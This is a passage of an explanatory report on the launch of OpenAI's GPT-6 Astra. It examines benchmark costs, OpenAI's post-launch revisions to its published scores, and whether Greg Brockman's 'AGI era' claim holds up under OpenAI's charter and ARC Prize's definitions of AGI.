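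Astra looks better once cost is included. Its price per token is the same as that of Fable 5 and 5.1, but in the coding tests it cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5 for the same score, so it must have used far fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra cost about as much per coding task as Sol, although Astra's price per token is two and a half times as high.

The saving was smaller on the Intelligence Index. At max effort, Astra cost 75% more per task there than Sol. Its price per token was 2.5 times as high, so it used about 30% fewer tokens if the mix of input and output stayed the same. For a customer who already used Sol, Astra was a clear improvement for coding, but whether it was an improvement for other work depended on the task.

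The French trade site LeMagIT reported on 4 September that a second testing company, Vals AI, had also found no major advance overall. It said Astra's strengths were programming and fewer hallucinations, and put the price increase at 83%.

These results test OpenAI's broad claim better than ARC-AGI-3 does, because they cover many kinds of work and come from testers who don't sell models. Still, an index depends on which tests its makers include and how they weight them. Artificial Analysis replaced its index a day later with a version that had harder tasks and more private tests. Fable 5.1's lead of about five points is good evidence against calling Astra the most intelligent model in the world, but Astra still has large leads on individual tests in science and mathematics.

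### The scores OpenAI changed after the launch

OpenAI's table didn't stay the same on launch day. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that five metrics had changed between the version that OpenAI withdrew and the one most readers saw. OpenAI then changed several of them again. The following table shows the changes she describes in most detail, together with the scores on OpenAI's page on 5 September:

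| Test | Model | 3 Sept, 2:23 p.m. | 3 Sept, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept | 5 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

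All five scores were back at their original values within two days. In the meantime, many readers saw the version from the afternoon of 3 September, where Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics was double that in the first version.

Before publication, OpenAI had also replaced the draft's ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6% with 99.9%. This change is the easiest to check because ARC Prize measured both scores.

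OpenAI told Fortune that it had "made fixes to ensure the numbers represent our best estimate". It said that scores vary by a few points depending on the checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the software around the model and the run.

This is plausible for most of the changes, but less so for Fable 5.1's mathematics score, which fell by almost ten points. The published FrontierMath scores fit a test of about 41 problems, so each problem is worth 2.4 points. Fable 5.1 would have gone from 36 solved problems to 32, then to 34 and back to 36. Random variation of that size is possible in such a small test, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced the result three times, and OpenAI hasn't said what it corrected.

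Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, were more critical and called the practice "benchmaxxing", TNW reports. They also looked for the hallucination test in the system card, where OpenAI describes a model's safety testing, and found "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions.

Their complaint about missing details is hard to dispute. Without knowing how many questions the hallucination test has, readers can't tell how to interpret the change from 4.2% to 2%. It could come from a handful of answers if the test has a few hundred questions, but it would need a real change in the model or the grading if the test has tens of thousands.

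The charge of benchmaxxing fits the facts less well. OpenAI gave up the better hallucination score a day later. It doubled Sol's score on ExploitBench, which made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller, and raised two Anthropic scores on HealthBench Professional. TNW mentions the HealthBench change but still says the edits mostly favoured OpenAI, which is true of those made on launch day.

TNW also recalls that in 2025 critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version that the public couldn't get. Yann LeCun later said the company had fudged the results. Nobody has shown anything comparable for Astra, though OpenAI acknowledges that its scores come from its research environment or its API and that ChatGPT may give slightly different answers.

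Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI data company Snorkel AI defended OpenAI in Fortune, saying that scores often change in the last hours before a launch because companies are still settling the checkpoint, configuration, harness and grading. A change in the harness or grading could explain a new score for Fable 5.1, but a late checkpoint can't, because that model was already on the market and OpenAI doesn't control it.

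Chen suggested that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a published score. OpenAI already does something like this in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a public change log. Two entries dated 9 September explain revisions to the sections on alignment and on how the model reasons about being tested. The launch announcement had no such log on 5 September, only a note about one of the revised scores.

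That note shows why a log would help. OpenAI had told Fortune that it might withdraw Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench because customers couldn't buy the reasoning level behind it. In the note, it instead blames the 5.5% on the test's 300-turn limit, which it says real customers wouldn't face. The first explanation implies that 5.5% is the realistic score, while the second implies that 11.5% is.

None of the documented changes affected whether Astra scored higher than Anthropic's models. Astra led Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath by about 10 to 20 points in every version. On HealthBench Professional, it still led after OpenAI raised the Anthropic scores. The changes are a reason to distrust small differences in the table and to save a copy of any score one plans to quote.

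### The newest models in December 2026

Both companies have replaced the models they were selling in September. ARC Prize has tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so on its tests there is now the direct comparison that was missing at the launch. The Standard-harness scores come from Faisal and the others from ARC Prize's list:

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
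| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 70.3% | 81.2% | Anthropic, by 10.9 points |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 100% | 97.7% | OpenAI, by 2.3 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | 93.8% | OpenAI, by 2.0 points |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | 98.5% | Tie |

(ARC Prize has a single row for GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, so on the two older tests the score could belong to either.)

In three of the four comparisons, the scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish the models. The only clear lead is Anthropic's, with the Standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra finishes the games perfectly with OpenAI's memory features, and Fable 5.2 does almost as well with the adapter.

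## Does the result support "Welcome to the AGI era"?

The result doesn't support the claim by itself. Astra's near-perfect score removes one good argument against calling it AGI, since in the spring people could play these games and leading models couldn't. But a model could play all of them perfectly and still not meet OpenAI's or ARC Prize's definition of AGI. Greg Brockman, whose words started the debate, seems to have been thinking more about computer use than ARC-AGI-3.

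### What Brockman said

Brockman's other remarks at the briefing were more careful than "Welcome to the AGI era". He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to The New Stack's report, which Siegler quotes. Forlini reports him saying that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first such model. According to the Australian technology magazine Information Age, he thought that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about now, and that "it might be about this model".

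A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The trigger was part of an earlier agreement with Microsoft. Without it, calling a model AGI commits OpenAI to much less than it once would have.

Brockman did give his own opinion, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). Fried reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), citing the Washington Post, says he told reporters that Astra qualifies. That is a little stronger than the words other reporters quoted, but it is a fair reading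 of "we're there".

He explained further in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the launch and came out the day after. The interviewer asked whether AI systems that need fewer and fewer rules will become uncontrollable. Brockman answered that "we're into the AGI era now", and that safety, security and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) were becoming almost the bottleneck to development. So the remark was partly about how fast OpenAI should go.

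He was less sure in the interview which model takes AI past most people's threshold for AGI, though he thought it would be one of three: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". He recalled that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and said it hadn't turned out like that.

The word "era" fits a gradual transition to AGI, but it also makes the claim very hard to test. If the era might have started one model earlier or later, no result for Astra could show that Brockman was wrong.

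### The evidence he gave

Forlini links Brockman's "AGI era" to computer use, which Brockman called Astra's headline advance in the Stratechery interview. Brockman already had the idea of an AI that sees the pixels on a screen and controls the keyboard and mouse when he helped found OpenAI in 2015. Such a system could in principle do anything a person does on a computer. Until now, developers have had to write a separate connector for each program, and many programs have no interface for one.

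Computer use is closer to real work than a grid game is, so it is better evidence for a claim about AGI. But Astra's improvement there was not a sudden leap. Franzen reports that Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and needed about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from July, was only 2.4 points behind Astra, so a model nearly as good on this test already existed.

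Brockman also mentioned the "skills" that OpenAI painstakingly built up over the year, which are instructions that show its models the right way to do things at the company. He said a number of them now make Astra perform worse because it finds better approaches than the ones they describe. One would expect this of a model that generalises well, but he gave no figures.

Brockman doesn't appear to have argued that the ARC-AGI-3 score proves the slogan. He doesn't mention the test in the interview, and when he posted on X on launch day that "arc-agi-3 is now saturated", he said nothing about AGI itself. But many readers must have seen both the slogan and the 99.9% that afternoon, and the test has AGI in its name, so it was natural for them to take the score as proof.

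### "An irrelevant marketing term"

Days before the briefing, Sam Altman called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" in Sources' podcast episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. Only paying subscribers can hear the full episode, but Information Age quotes the remarks. When the host asked how significant it would be to declare AGI, Altman said "I don't think it matters". He said people at OpenAI talk much more about a continuous ramp towards superintelligence.

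In the same conversation, though, Altman said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that many people would look at current models and think it had arrived. So he and Brockman largely agreed about the technology but disagreed about whether the word was worth using. Siegler concluded that Brockman had used AGI as a marketing term, just as Altman had described it.

Altman's dislike of the term wasn't new. Fortune (2025) reported that he had called it "not a super-useful term" on CNBC a year earlier. But he has gone on making predictions about it:

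- In a podcast in the summer of 2026, he said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.
- On 30 August the Japanese site Ledge.ai reported, in *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026), that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that could be called AGI by the end of the year. It put Astra at the level of an intern in AI research.
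- At a preview for important customers, he said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called that "a very AGI-like thing". Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quotes this.

If Ledge.ai reported him correctly, Altman placed AGI slightly after Astra, only days before Brockman suggested that Astra might be AGI. The term is vague enough that both could be describing the same model accurately.

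### Two definitions

OpenAI's charter, its founding statement of purpose, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Forlini misstated this, writing that OpenAI had once required AGI to do *all* such work at least as well as humans, which is a much stricter requirement than "most". The Next Web used another of OpenAI's definitions, systems that are generally smarter than humans.

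ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

| | OpenAI's charter | ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| What the system must do | Work | Learn new skills |
| How widely | Most economically valuable work | Any skill a human can acquire |
| How well | Better than humans | As efficiently as humans |

A system could meet one definition and fail the other. If a company spent years training a model separately for every common job until it did each one better than people, the model would meet the charter's definition. It would still fail ARC Prize's if it learned anything new slowly. A model that learned every skill as quickly as a person, and then performed only as well as one, would meet ARC Prize's definition but not the charter's, because it wouldn't outperform people.

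### What 99.9% shows under the charter

The charter compares AI with people at work, and the score shows very little about that comparison because nobody plays these games for a living. The score is some evidence of autonomy, since Astra played hundreds of moves without instructions or help. But most workers have training and experience, and beating first-time players at an unfamiliar game doesn't show that a model can beat an accountant at accounting.

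OpenAI's GDPval test, which measures performance on economically valuable work, is much closer to the company's definition of AGI. TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials contained no GDPval result for Astra. This was an odd omission in a launch that ended with a claim about AGI. It doesn't show that Astra did badly, because companies drop tests for many reasons, but it left OpenAI without the result that would have best supported Brockman's claim.

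The other evidence about work, from AutomationBench and Artificial Analysis, was mixed. It falls far short of showing that Astra outperforms humans at most valuable work, though it doesn't rule that out.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the charter's definition. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition ranks productivity above things like care and ethical judgement. This is a good reason not to treat the charter's threshold as scientific, but OpenAI can still be held to it because the company chose it.

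### What it shows under ARC Prize's definition

Here the score is real evidence. ARC-AGI-3 is about acquiring skills, and Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level.

The word "any" makes ARC Prize's definition hard to confirm with a test. ARC Prize builds its tests to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. A bad score shows that there is a gap, but a perfect score only rules one out for what the test covers, so somebody then has to look elsewhere. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would eat his hat if there weren't "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". One such thing that Astra couldn't learn would be enough for it to fail ARC Prize's definition, but would hardly matter under the charter.

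Astra also did not meet ARC Prize's expectation that an AGI should solve the games in the Standard harness. Brockman would presumably reject that requirement. He told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system's memory sits in the model or in a scratchpad, as long as the system learns and adapts as one would expect of a real AI.

How far the 99.9% should move anyone depends on how likely a model that isn't AGI would be to get the same score:

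odds after the result = odds before the result × P(score if AGI) / P(score if not AGI)

Say someone gave Astra a 10% chance of being AGI beforehand (odds of 1 to 9) and was certain that an AGI would ace the games. The result should raise their estimate to 53% if a lesser model had a 10% chance of acing them too, but only to 18% if a lesser model had a 50% chance. The starting figure is invented, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on a lesser model's chance of acing the games.

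In March, when every leading model scored below 1%, the first assumption looked reasonable. It looks less reasonable now that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 have also come close to the maximum. Anyone who treats Astra's score as proof of AGI should call those models AGI too. Brockman might accept that, since he spoke of an era, not a single model.

### Why ARC Prize didn't call it AGI

ARC Prize called the result "a major milestone worth celebrating" but wrote in the same post, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Both founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, reviewed the post before it came out, so they presumably agree with that statement.

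According to the post, ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test wouldn't be proof of AGI. If so, it isn't moving the goalposts now, though it might have a motive to, since an organisation that makes tests of the distance to AGI would have less to do if AGI arrived. It also has good reasons for its position, because the games have deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals and stay within a tightly bounded format.

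In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If clicking a control lengthens an arm once, it will do so every time, so one careful experiment can establish the rule. Most of life is less predictable. A sales email that fails on Monday might have worked on Tuesday, so a person has to learn from many examples and still can't be certain.

The goals are closed-ended because the designers fixed them in advance and the game moves to the next level when the player reaches one. A player who guesses the goal wrongly eventually finds out, because the game doesn't advance. Someone asked to improve a hospital's staff rota gets no such signal. They have to decide what "better" means, and the nurses and the finance department may disagree about whether the new rota is better.

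In ARC-AGI-3, everything relevant is on the grid, whereas much of the difficulty in ordinary problems is working out which facts are relevant.

These limits also make the test useful, because ARC Prize couldn't have compared Astra with people as exactly without fixed goals and countable actions.

### Who agreed with Brockman?

The best-known supporter of the AGI claim outside OpenAI was Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who wrote on social media on 7 September that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more to come.

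TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. He based the first on the popularity of AI agents. Huang knows the industry well, but he sells the chips, and he had already announced AGI before Astra existed, so his statement can't count as evidence that Astra made the difference.

There is a better argument for Brockman's view. No single person outperforms other humans at most economically valuable work, or could learn every skill that some human has learned. Both definitions therefore set a standard that no person meets, yet we call people generally intelligent. Astra can work out unfamiliar games, solve very hard mathematics problems, write software and operate a computer through its screen. A researcher from ten years ago who was shown these abilities without the marketing might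 well have called Astra AGI.

This argument is fairly strong if "general" means broad, but it fails if the word means having no large gaps, which is how Walsh and ARC Prize use it. People can't do everything either, but almost everyone has a basic competence at everyday things. A system that solves research mathematics but fails at something an eight-year-old can do would have very uneven intelligence. More benchmarks can show how uneven Astra is, but they can't settle which meaning of "general" is right.

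Johnson goes further and says no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge the claim against, which is why she doesn't believe Astra has achieved it. Her argument is equally a reason not to be confident that Astra hasn't.

### Marcus: praise for the notes, doubts about AGI

Gary Marcus, who might have been expected to dismiss the result, called Astra "pretty impressive" and probably a genuine advance. He has argued for nearly a decade, often against fierce opposition, that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. He saw Astra's compact notes about the games as models of this kind, and found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product was using them.

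Marcus thinks the key question is how robust the ability is. He wrote that success on ARC-AGI isn't proof of AGI, despite the test's name. He expected Astra to perform best in fields where a computer can check the answer, and to have "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had received an advance look at Astra.

His question about robustness is the right one to ask after a score of 99.9%, because ARC-AGI-3 results can't settle it. They show that Astra builds accurate models of small worlds with exact rules, but not whether it can do the same for an office, where many of the rules are unwritten.

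Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since provided some evidence on this. It plays the semi-private games perfectly with the adapter, so it works out the unstated goal of every one. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains that it has great trouble working out what its user wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he credits it with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", and says that most of the feedback on it has been negative. Altman has conceded that OpenAI has "more work ahead" on making its new models nice to work with.

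This fits what Marcus expected, though it is one writer's judgement of a different model, and an annoying assistant can still be very capable. It also suggests that guessing a game's goal, where reaching the next level confirms the guess, is a different skill from understanding what a person meant.

### What ARC Prize wants to test next

ARC Prize says it is considering two subjects for its next benchmarks. One is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build an even better one. The other is open-ended innovation, which means producing something new and worthwhile when nobody has set a goal with a known answer.

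There is already some evidence of both. OpenAI said that Astra was its first model trained with significant supervision from earlier models, and Siegler thinks that if this speeds up, it will matter far more than any declaration of AGI. As for innovation, Fried reports that Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.

Testing self-improvement or open-ended innovation would probably force ARC Prize to change its method. So far it has relied on tasks that ordinary people can solve without preparation, which means a model's failure shows a gap between AI and people in general. Few people could improve an AI model in a 90-minute session, so a test of self-improvement would have to compare models with specialists or with each other, and a low score would no longer show that gap. For open-ended innovation, someone would also have to judge whether a new idea is good, because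 counting actions can't measure that.

The main positions appear to have changed little by early December. Brockman had not publicly withdrawn his claim, and ARC Prize had not upgraded its verdict, even though several more models had come close to the maximum score. The period covered by Altman's forecast of an internal system that one could call AGI still had a few weeks left.
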